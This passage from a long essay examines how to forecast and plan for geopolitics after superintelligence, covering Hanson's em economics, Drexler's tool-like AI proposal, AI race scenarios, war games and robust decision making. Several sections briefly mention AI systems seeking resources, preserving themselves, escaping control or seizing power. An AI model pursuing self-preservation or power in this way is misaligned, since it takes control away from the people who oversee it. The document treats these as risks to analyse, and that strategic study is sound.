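### Changing one assumption in "The Age of Em"

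Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to forecast a world after a change of this size. Hanson adds one assumption, that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy, or "em" (short for emulation), on a computer. Because an em behaves like the person whose brain it copies, Hanson can use ordinary economics and findings about human behaviour to forecast the rest of that world.

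Wages show how the method works. Suppose an em lawyer earns $60,000 a year and costs $5,000 a year to run. Anyone with the hardware can profit by making another copy, and the extra lawyers push the wage down until it is close to $5,000. Employers would also copy the best lawyers instead of hiring average ones, so most ems would descend from a fairly small number of people. Biological humans could hardly earn a living from work, but those who owned land or shares could become very rich, because cheap labour would make the economy grow quickly.

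A state that limited copying could keep wages higher, but a rival without limits would have far more workers. Measures of power that use population would also depend on whether ems count as people. Suppose a country's output grows a hundredfold while a thousand ems join each human inhabitant. On Beckley's measure, output squared divided by population, the country becomes about ten times as powerful if the ems count and 10,000 times as powerful if they don't.

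The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's book assumes ems are just as human as anyone else and says very little about the lives of biological humans. Hanson replied that these were complaints about language and emphasis, but Caplan's first point matters more than that to a forecaster. The wage argument would work for any worker that is cheap to copy, conscious or not. But Hanson's conclusions about how ems would live and organise themselves depend on their having human minds, which AI systems trained differently might not have.

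Vinge was fairly impressed by an earlier article in which Hanson applied economics to the singularity. According to Hanson, Vinge wrote that it produced "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", though some weirdness appeared towards the end.

Hanson's approach also needs many independent buyers and sellers. A grant proposal for another of his projects, which Open Philanthropy published, describes economics as mainly the analysis of "multi-polar social scenarios". A singleton could set the number of ems and their wages by decree, and supply and demand would then predict very little.

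### Which claims have more than one support

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler rejects the assumption behind much of this reasoning that very capable AI must be an agent with aims of its own. He argues that intelligence is a resource. Evolution shaped animals to survive, but developers train AI models to perform tasks. A system told to finish a job on time and within budget has reason to use few resources and no reason to seek more than the job needs. Drexler proposes that several AI systems suggest competing plans and people choose among them. Specialised systems would then carry out limited parts of the chosen plan while others look for faults.

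Drexler accepts that an AI with unlimited, lasting goals would probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, but he thinks people can choose not to build one. Competition may make that choice difficult, since a government might give its AI broader goals to gain speed.

But even complete success would leave governments and companies in place, and they already have lasting goals. Drexler's objection therefore does much more to weaken forecasts that AI systems will seize power than forecasts that states will use AI to seek it. It also implies that the period after superintelligence would be less strange than Vinge expected, because familiar actors would still make the important choices.

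Unknown physics is harder to allow for. A new source of energy would raise the limit on growth, and a new weapon could change who survives. One comment on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, holding a large share of the world's resources would no longer make a country or group secure.

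| Claim about the period after superintelligence | What supports it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful actors will gather much more energy and computing power | Convergence, selection, and the economics of ems | Strict limits that everyone obeys |
| Human labour will earn little | Selection and the economics of ems | Laws that reserve work for people |
| Starting shares of resources will persist | Strategy-stealing, or a treaty that AI enforces | Advantages of size, or of ruthless values |
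| Yearly doubling of energy use will end within about 44 years | Physics | New physics |
| One set of values will rule for thousands of years | Lock-in | Any small risk that never goes away |

The claim about energy and computing power is the safest claim about behaviour, because it doesn't require knowing anyone's final goals and it holds whether AI systems or governments are in charge. The limit on energy growth rests on only one premise, but physicists have tested that premise far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a theory of superintelligent agents.

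The three supports for the first claim are not fully independent. Selection and the economics of ems both require continued competition, so neither would apply under a singleton. Convergence would still apply, because a singleton would also have uses for energy, but the singleton might not hurry to collect it. A forecaster should therefore be more confident that the energy will eventually be valuable to whoever rules than that anyone will race for it.

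None of the claims in the table favours the United States or China, so a forecast of which country will be the powerful actor still depends on their positions before the transition.

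## Scenarios and war games

A forecaster who can't tell which country will be ahead when superintelligence arrives can still use scenarios to work out what would follow in each case. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it doesn't need a probability.

In scenario planning, planners usually pick a few important uncertainties, combine their possible outcomes, and write a story for each combination. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND during the Cold War, partly to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what each side would do next. The oil company Shell made it famous. Its planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 oil crisis, and Shell came through the crisis much better than its competitors, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues recount in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

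### Eight worlds from three questions

Former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the US government, applied this method in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs article. They start from three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or level off at systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and spreading what already exists? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

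| World | AI progress | Copying | China | What the United States would mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise to get there first, and talk to China about loss of control |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety, reassure other countries |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep pace while strengthening defences against AI-enabled attacks |
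| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead, and invest in robotics |
| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to improve safety and spread the gains |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into use abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G networks |

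The United States would need nearly opposite policies in Worlds One and Seven, although China is racing in both. In World One, it might need a second Manhattan Project. It would push export controls as far as it could enforce them and guard its model weights, training data and data centres against theft. In World Seven, secrecy gains little because rivals soon copy everything. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of its systems, and to help pay for data centres and networks in other countries. Export controls would do little good there and could slow the spread of American technology.

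If a government followed the World One plan in World Seven, it would keep its AI at home while other countries built their infrastructure on Chinese models. If it followed the World Seven plan in World One, it could give away a decisive strategic advantage.

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to attach probabilities to the worlds, which is hard because the three answers affect each other. If each answer were an independent coin toss, every world would have a 12.5% chance. But China is more likely to race if it believes superintelligence is coming. Suppose it races 80% of the time when superintelligence is achievable and 20% of the time when it isn't, and the other two answers stay at 50%. World One then has a 20% chance and World Two only 5%. World Two might not last long, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence.

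The matrix also groups very different outcomes in the same world. World One includes a future in which the United States controls its superintelligence and one in which nobody does. Sullivan and Feldman would add a question about whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous once it was clearly within reach, but by then a government would have little time to prepare for either outcome.

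### Other ways to divide the future

RAND also describes eight futures, but sorts them by how centralised AGI development is and by geopolitical outcome. Sorting by outcome ensures that planners look at unwelcome results, including ones RAND considers unlikely. Sullivan and Feldman's questions are more useful for early warning, because intelligence agencies can watch how quickly rivals copy a breakthrough, but can see an outcome only when it is too late to change it.

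The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis, which involves listing the possible values of every important factor, forming all the combinations, and discarding those that make no sense. Its team started with 25 factors and dropped those that were mostly causes of other factors, such as a public backlash, or mostly results of other factors, such as job losses. Nine yes-or-no factors remained, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether powerful open-weight models exist, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have a binding agreement.

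Nine such factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team describes four rules for discarding some of them. One rule excludes a government-backed arms race in a world without automated AI research. The four rules leave 210 combinations, which the team grouped into about ten stories by judging which differences mattered. Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts. Some doubted that an arms race had to end in open conflict, and the team added a second ending in which the rivalry simply continues.

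One of the four rules may have removed an important future for strategic competition, in which a Chinese developer leads all others by at least a year. The rule excludes worlds without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The team considered this combination impossible, and it is if the leader is American. But if the leader is Chinese, both conditions hold, because the best American developer is behind the best Chinese one.

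The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, useful but limited AI spreads widely. In Big AI, a few companies gain great power. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

The team gave the scenarios no probabilities, but readers can still check them against events. It expected the best score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, to be no more than about 1 at the end of 2025 in Plateau and 1.21 in Take-off. The actual score was 1.13. Plateau also had progress levelling off by late 2026, which didn't happen. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British government's science office (GO-Science), is a similar set of five scenarios built from six uncertainties. It left out any government action so that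 officials could test their own policies against each scenario.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the future into four successive phases. First, both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it, and finally both do. This fits well with Sullivan and Feldman's matrix, because the ease of copying largely determines how long only one country has AGI. If China were four months behind, that phase would last four months, which is hardly enough time to build a factory. CNAS warns that the phases could blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. A government might then believe it was still in the first phase when its rival had already reached the third.

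### One story in detail

The AI Futures Project writes long narratives instead of sorting futures into categories. *AI 2027*, its 2025 forecast, ends either in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, introduces a successor scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts. In Plan A, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

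In the agreement at the centre of the story, the two governments trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides inspect, so neither has to trust the other (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). They raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the most brilliant humans, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. China could still build a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips. The group estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage, which gives the two governments a deadline.

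A detailed story faces the conjunction problem, meaning that every added condition makes the whole less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

On average, events would follow the story for only 3.6 steps. The result depends heavily on how closely the steps are connected. If the first step has an 80% chance, and its happening makes each later step 95% likely, the whole story has a 50% chance.

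People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one, because details make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was only one of the ways relations could be suspended.

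The AI Futures Project accepts most of this. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says that a story can make its writers overconfident and tie them too closely to one future, and that it hides which steps they are sure of, since a narrator can't easily say that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". The group's remedies are long notes, policies that would also work in other futures, and more scenarios with different starting points.

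The group writes its scenarios in detail because doing so exposes problems that a summary would hide. A politician can promise to beat China to AGI without saying what the United States would do next, but a scenario writer has to decide whether it would sabotage China's laboratories, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. The writer also has to check that each actor is following its own interests. While drafting their plan, the group's members wanted both countries to pause before AI became better than human programmers. They then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

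Unequal growth created another difficulty. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, even if both countries had equally good AI. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

Plan A deliberately makes one large exception to its own standard. Other countries follow their interests, but the United States makes only good decisions. A reader of the group's blog objected that some leaders act on whim or pride, so the assumption about other countries may also be too simple. The group doesn't expect the plan to come true. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the group gives the plan a 3 to 15% chance and a continued race a 25 to 50% chance.

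### Checking for coherence and working backward

Drexler proposes two ways to improve scenarios. The first is to test whether a scenario is coherent, because in many scenarios AI has enormous abilities in one area while the rest of the world stays as it is today. A forecaster can list every ability that AI has in the scenario, then ask who else would have it and what else they would do with it. Suppose a country's AI designs a new missile in a week. The scenario is incoherent if only the missile changes, because the same AI could probably also design decoys, find flaws in the missile's software and plan a factory, and a rival a few months behind could soon do all of this too.

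The Centre for Future Generations did part of this work by discarding combinations of factors that couldn't occur together. But checking pairs of factors can't reveal an ability that none of the factors covers.

Drexler's second proposal is to start from a good outcome and reason backward to what would have to happen first. If the goal is a working agreement between the United States and China in 2030, the two governments would need a way to inspect each other's data centres by then. Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one to two years to prepare, so work on it should start by 2028, before anyone knows whether the two governments will agree.

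Backward reasoning partly avoids the conjunction problem, because a government can choose some of the steps instead of having to predict them, but it can't choose its rival's steps. If a plan requires six American steps and four Chinese ones, and China takes each of its steps with 80% probability, the plan has only a 41% chance of success even if the United States carries out all six of its own. The method shows what a good outcome requires, but a forecaster still has to estimate how likely that outcome is.

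### Playing out the race

A war game replaces a scenario's single author with several players with different goals, so nobody can decide in advance what the rival will do. In the game Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the American government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, most with eight to twelve players.

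Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort between AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Research moves along a fixed tree of technologies towards AI that would bring transformative change.

The companies usually sided with their own governments, and teams in every game stole model weights or research secrets. In about a third of the more recent games, China used force against Taiwan mainly to get its chip factories. This slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated. Facilitators nearly always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns.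 No team ever took it, even though many players already worried about AI risk.

The rules and the choice of players may explain several of the other patterns.

| Recurring outcome | What in the game may have produced it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could respond | The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early |
| Several teams reached the most advanced AI on the last turn | All teams act at the same time and can see that the game is ending |
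| The side that was behind attacked | Players don't have to live with the results of a war |
| China took AI safety seriously | Mostly European and American players, many of them already interested in AI risk, played China |
| American elections upset agreements | The rules call an election every two turns, and players found it hard to switch between parties |

The frequencies are therefore weak evidence about the real world. An attack in half of all games would not mean a 50% chance of war. The records are also thin, with a completed form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three people who compiled the findings had also helped design and run the game, and they regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent.

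Games are much better at finding possibilities. If one team defeats a plan by stealing the leader's model on the last turn, the plan has a weakness, even if that never happens again. Games can also show that a move tempts people who had expected to resist it, as happened with the teams that refused to wait. To surprise the players, the designers had AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and the faster pace turned out to be closer to what happened.

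RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, are narrower. Participants face a single national security crisis caused by advanced AI and discuss it with someone playing the national security adviser. This format leaves out the long chain of moves and countermoves, but it comes closer to the decisions officials would face. It also depends less on a game designer's guesses about how technologies follow one another.

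### Whether scenarios improve judgement

The evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions is weak. Shell's success in 1973 is one case, and people remember it because it went well. Business-school articles rarely cover companies whose scenarios left out the next crisis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think their game made players more willing to believe in very large changes from AI and more humble about their own plans. But these are the facilitators' impressions, and taking large changes more seriously improves a player's judgement only if such changes are likely.

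Scenarios can make forecasts worse. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that people who plan from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, adjusting their first estimate too little. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts who imagined many possible futures in detail gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, made this mistake the most. Planners can correct part of it by making the probabilities sum to 100%, which is a good reason to give scenarios even rough probabilities.

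*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defends the method on other grounds, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably, so strategists should compare how their options perform across several plausible futures. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that planners who use scenarios are better prepared. Researchers could test this by giving scenarios to a randomly chosen half of a group of planners, then putting the whole group through a simulated crisis that none of the scenarios described. If the planners who had studied the scenarios responded no better than the others, the method would mainly be teaching people to recognise situations they had already read about.

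### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about governments can affect the events they predict, because governments read them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, read AI 2027. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to TIMEWELL. None of this shows that the scenario changed a decision, but it does show that forecasters can no longer assume their work has no effect on what they forecast.

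Some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states would race to AGI because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A widely believed forecast of such an advantage could therefore start the race, even if the advantage never appeared. Suppose the chance of an all-out race is

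20% + 0.6 × published forecast

If a forecaster publishes a 20% chance of a race, the forecast itself raises the chance to 32%, so it is too low. Publishing 32% raises the chance to 39%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate, because 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%. That forecast also makes a race more likely than a lower one would, so a forecaster who wants to avoid a race has a reason to publish a lower number.

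Publishing a warning can reduce the risk it describes. For example, if people respond with precautions, the chance of losing control of AI might be 30% minus half the published forecast. A forecaster who announces 30% would then cut the real chance to 15%, and would later look alarmist. To score the forecast fairly, a judge needs to know what response the forecaster assumed. Forecasters can make this clear by publishing two numbers, one assuming people ignore the warning and one assuming they act on it.

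Strategic competition makes the problem worse because the rival also reads the forecasts. CNAS publicly advises the United States to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Both are sensible to plan for, but a Chinese official who reads that advice has a new reason to expect the United States to interfere, and may respond by hiding China's progress or speeding it up. A government can avoid this by keeping its war games secret, but it then loses the outside criticism that might have exposed mistakes in them.

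## Choosing a strategy when the forecast may be wrong

A government has to order submarines, set export controls and approve power stations before anyone knows which forecast was right. A plan based only on the forecast it finds most convincing can do great harm if that forecast is wrong, as Sullivan and Feldman's World One and World Seven show.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed robust decision making, a method for choosing a strategy under deep uncertainty. They call uncertainty deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, at least one of three things: how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. People who plan for AGI disagree about all three. Planners who use the method look for a strategy that does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

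### Robust decision making step by step

1. Planners list the strategies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, and the ways in which different people would measure success.
2. They build a computer model that connects these, and run every strategy through hundreds to millions of futures. Each future is a different guess about how the world works.
3. They search for futures in which a promising strategy fails, and work out what those futures have in common.
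4. They revise the strategy or add a new one, and run everything again.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Nobody could put exact numbers on many of the model's inputs, such as how much expensive energy slows growth, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the whole range. The researchers identified the five inputs that mattered most. The combined policy did best if it was at least moderately likely both that climate damage would be serious and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about how new technologies spread. A government can use a result like this without settling on a best guess, because it only has to judge whether both conditions are at least moderately likely.

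Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy was robust, whether governments kept their present policies, sped them up slightly or made a crash effort. The most promising strategy set ten-year milestones for environmental performance and adjusted policy every year to reach them, as long as costs stayed below a limit. Popper, Lempert and Bankes call such a limit a "safety valve" in *Shaping the Future* (2005). Robust strategies are often adaptive in this way because a plan that can change depends less on a correct forecast.

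### An invented example

Suppose a government considers three possible futures. AI may level off (plateau), advance quickly while rivals copy each breakthrough (fast and copied), or advance quickly while the leader keeps its breakthroughs to itself (fast and closed). The government can race to AGI, cooperate with its rival under inspection, or hedge by keeping strong laboratories while it prepares defences and inspections. The payoffs below are invented.

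| Strategy | Plateau | Fast and copied | Fast and closed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 40 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Cooperating | 70 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Hedging | 60 | 65 | 65 | 25 |

Regret is the gap between a strategy's payoff in a world and the best payoff available there. In the fast and copied world, racing gives 30 and cooperating gives 80, so racing has a regret of 50. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should hedge.

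Hedging isn't the best strategy in any of the three worlds, so a planner who chose whatever was best in the most worlds would never pick it. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this problem to vote-splitting. Suppose 40% of voters want only a carbon tax, while 60% want a tax with subsidies but split evenly between two versions of the subsidy. The tax alone wins with 40%, against 30% for each version. If people could vote for every option they found acceptable, one of the policies with subsidies would probably win. Looking for a strategy that is acceptable in many worlds works similarly.

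Planners who are willing to use probabilities can compare average payoffs instead. Let p be the chance of the fast and closed world, and split the rest evenly between the other two. The expected payoffs are

racing = 35 + 55p

cooperating = 75 − 55p

hedging = 62.5 + 2.5p

Cooperating is best if p is below about 22%, hedging is best from there to about 52%, and racing is best above that. Two officials who put p at 25% and 50% can therefore agree to hedge without resolving their disagreement about p, but they would have to resolve it if their estimates were 10% and 70%, because the first favors cooperating and the second favors racing.

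### What is wrong with regret

The regret rule doesn't use probabilities. If the chance of the fast and closed world is 95%, racing has an expected payoff of 87 and hedging has 65, but the rule still selects hedging.

The rule's choice also depends on which futures the planners list. If they add a world in which advanced AI is very hard to control, with payoffs of −100 for racing, 60 for cooperating and −20 for hedging, hedging's largest regret rises to 80. Cooperating's largest regret is still 70, so the rule now favours cooperating, even if everyone puts the chance of the new world at one in a million.

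Adding a strategy to the list can also change which one the rule selects, even when the rule rejects the new strategy. In the three original worlds, for example, a crash programme might pay 130 in the fast and closed world and nothing in the other two. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best available payoff in the fast and closed world, which increases hedging's largest regret to 65 while racing's stays at 50. The rule therefore now selects racing.

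Some planners count the futures in which a strategy does acceptably well. If a regret of 20 or less is acceptable, racing passes in one world out of three, and cooperating and hedging each pass in two. Suppose the modellers then split the fast and closed world into five versions by the length of the leader's head start, with the same payoffs in each. Racing now passes in five worlds out of seven and the others in only two, although the modellers have no new evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that such counting implicitly relies on probabilities, since it treats every listed future as equally likely. They add that the method's developers don't explain how small a regret has to be to count as small. If the limit were 25, hedging would pass in all three original worlds.

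A better use of the method is to test each strategy against many sets of probabilities, as Lempert and colleagues also allow. The thresholds of 22% and 52% are a simple version of this test. A government can use them to see how wrong its forecast would have to be before it should change its strategy.

It is unclear whether robust decision making leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is meant for choices whose effects take decades to appear, and that it is too recent for anyone to have seen those effects. Existing studies look at how officials use the tools and what they think of them. There is plenty of evidence that ordinary forecasts fail under deep uncertainty, but that doesn't show that robust decision making works.

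### Worlds nobody has listed

Planners can only add a world to the table once somebody has thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of Iceland, which built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904. Officials chose hydropower over imported coal without considering the effect on the climate. That effect is now one of the best reasons for their choice, so they were right partly by luck.

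Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts to imagine surprises that would break with current trends, added these surprises to the model, and retested their strategy. This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only surprises the experts can imagine.

A forecaster might also reserve some probability for "something else". Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) argue that nobody can judge the probability of a possibility no one has imagined. Steele and Stefánsson partly agree. They think a category for every possible omission is poorly defined, because nobody can survey all the ways the world might be and subtract the ones already listed. But they think a planner can sensibly use a narrower category for things the planner suspects are missing and may be able to describe later. In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to other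 weather they haven't thought of, such as mist.

They also offer a test for that 20%. The figure should equal the probability the person expects, on average, to assign to the missing possibility after learning what it is. Someone who expects to end up at 30% should say 30% now. Old forecasts could help set the number. If events had fallen outside planners' lists in three of ten similar cases, 30% would be a reasonable starting point.

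Steele and Stefánsson find no general rule for how the other probabilities should change when someone thinks of a new possibility. Often the chances of the old possibilities relative to each other should change too. For example, planners who had only thought about governments might realise that a company could build AGI and sell it worldwide. They would then have a new scenario to consider, and also a reason to think copying more likely than they did before.

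The payoffs are harder to estimate than the probabilities, because the model can't calculate how a strategy would do in a world nobody can describe. Steele and Stefánsson think a rough value is still possible, based on how similar surprises turned out. An official considering a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example, could expect its unforeseen effects to be bad, because those of earlier large technologies often were. This works fairly well for comparing a drastic step with doing nothing. It helps much less with choosing between racing, cooperating and hedging, because all three would put a government in situations it hasn't faced before, and past surprises are little guide to which would do best in an unlisted world.

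A planner can avoid inventing payoffs for the unlisted world by asking how large a difference between strategies there would change the decision. If the planner reserves 20% probability for that world and splits the other 80% evenly between the three listed ones, hedging stays best unless cooperating beats it in the unlisted world by at least 27 points, or racing beats it there by at least 40. If the planner reserves 50% instead, a seven-point advantage for cooperating is enough to change the decision. The more a planner expects to be surprised, the less weight the table should get, and the more sense it makes to hold things that are useful in almost any world, such as money, skilled people and a working line of communication with the rival government.

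### Forecasts that depend on what a government does

So far the example has assumed that a country's strategy doesn't affect how likely each of the three worlds is. That assumption was reasonable for the climate models, because the atmosphere doesn't react to a country's plans, but a rival state does. If one country races, its rival has more reason to keep breakthroughs secret, so a fast and closed world becomes more likely.

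Suppose the chance of that world is 60% if the government races, 40% if it hedges and 20% if it cooperates. The expected payoffs are then 68 for racing, 63.5 for hedging and 64 for cooperating, so racing is best. If a forecaster had given the government a single figure of 40%, it would have hedged. The result is uncomfortable because racing does well partly by helping to create the only world in which it is worthwhile, and if the rival reasons the same way, both will race.

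In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether any policy would change that chance. The researchers think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts, and they want forecasters to estimate how AI progress would differ under different investments, strategies and diplomatic arrangements.

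Conditional forecasts can mislead if readers take them as estimates of what a policy would achieve. Suppose relations between two states are equally likely to be good or bad, and the chance of war is 5% if they are good and 35% if they are bad. The states sign a treaty 80% of the time when relations are good and 20% of the time when they are bad, and the treaty has no effect on the chance of war. An accurate forecaster would still give an 11% chance of war if they sign and 29% if they don't. To estimate the treaty's effect, the forecaster has to compare cases in which relations are equally good, or imagine that a coin toss decided whether the states signed.

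### Triggers

The RAND review shows how quickly its subject changes. Language models wrote most of the first draft in late 2025, and human researchers directed, checked and revised their work. In early 2026, the review described AI performance on FrontierMath as far below that of experts, which was no longer true by September.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare contingency plans for AGI arriving soon and to define triggers, observable events that would lead them to revise a plan. Their two examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI systems doing more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off.

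They warn against trip wires that would set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single event changed policy dramatically. Experts argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. This warning is consistent with their advice to set triggers in advance, provided that a trigger only requires a government to reconsider its strategy. The weakness is that officials could then choose to do nothing. A government could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand who must meet, how soon, and which plans they must accept or reject in writing.

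Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments have to prepare the necessary laws and offices earlier because these take years to set up. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and infrastructure steadily whatever the forecasts, since stopping and starting wastes money and lets rivals gain an advantage.

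A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. A trigger set at tasks that take a person two weeks, or about 80 hours, is only about one doubling short of METR's 167-hour threshold for transformative AI. At the two doubling rates METR has estimated, it would give four to seven months' warning. That is enough time for a government to rewrite export rules but not to build a power station.

A government wouldn't learn much about its rival from either of the review's examples, since the review doesn't compare countries. In the invented example, both triggers would go off in both fast worlds, where the best strategies are opposites. Suppose the three worlds start out equally likely.

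| What the government learns before it chooses | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.3 |
| Whether AI will be fast | 66.7 |
| Whether the world is fast and closed | 80 |

Learning that AI progress is fast would help the government little, because it would hedge anyway. It would gain five times as much from learning whether the leader can keep its breakthroughs to itself. A state that wants triggers for changing its strategy should therefore measure how many months its rival takes to reproduce a new capability. This lag is harder to observe than the speed of progress, because companies may keep their best models private and rivals have good reason to hide how far behind they are.

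### Preparing for the worst, or for a late change of course

People often argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because being unready would do far more harm than being ready too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but note that it can justify almost any spending, since planners can always point to a possible catastrophe. Too much caution also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. It can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or keep people from attempting inventions. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, such as having experts in government who can test AI systems. This approach works for measures that are cheap compared with a fleet or a crash programme, but it helps little with the large choices, because few of them are good in every scenario.

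Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that AI could bring a larger shock this decade than three that recently disrupted American strategy, so leaders should have plans ready whether or not they expect fast AI progress. The attacks of September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's plan to concentrate on China. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but hadn't planned for the most difficult forms they might take.

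These examples are a persuasive case for having a plan, but they include only dangers that came true. An office that prepared for the worst form of every trend would have written many plans that nobody needed. Most of those would have taken little work, so this isn't a strong objection to writing them. It becomes a strong objection if planners start to believe that the worst will happen. A government that assumed it was in the fast and closed world would race, and racing is the worst choice in the table for the other two worlds.

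Drexler would prepare for a different change, a shift by the United States and China from competition to cooperation. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* accepts that governments will keep competing for now, because a proposal to reverse course today would be unrealistic. It recommends working out detailed plans for cooperation that the two countries could adopt late, but before a crisis. The work would include designing defensive weapons and inspections, studying how each side might come to see its interests differently, and talking unofficially with influential thinkers on the other side. Drexler expects the pressure for change to come from lasting uncertainty about who would win.

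The plan is attractive because it requires very little of governments today. But Drexler's plan depends on uncertainty about who will win, and that uncertainty might end just when it is needed. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* acknowledges that a state might become confident of victory late in the race, and warns that its adversary might then see a reason to strike first. A confident leader would also have much less interest in sharing. The two governments would therefore have to change course while both still doubted the outcome, and neither can be sure how long that doubt will last.

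Some preparations for a late change of strategy also have to go further than drafting documents. If inspection technology takes a year or two to develop, a finished treaty text is of little use to governments that have six months. Several years of racing could also make a late agreement harder to reach, because each side would be less willing to believe the other.

### When flexibility costs too much

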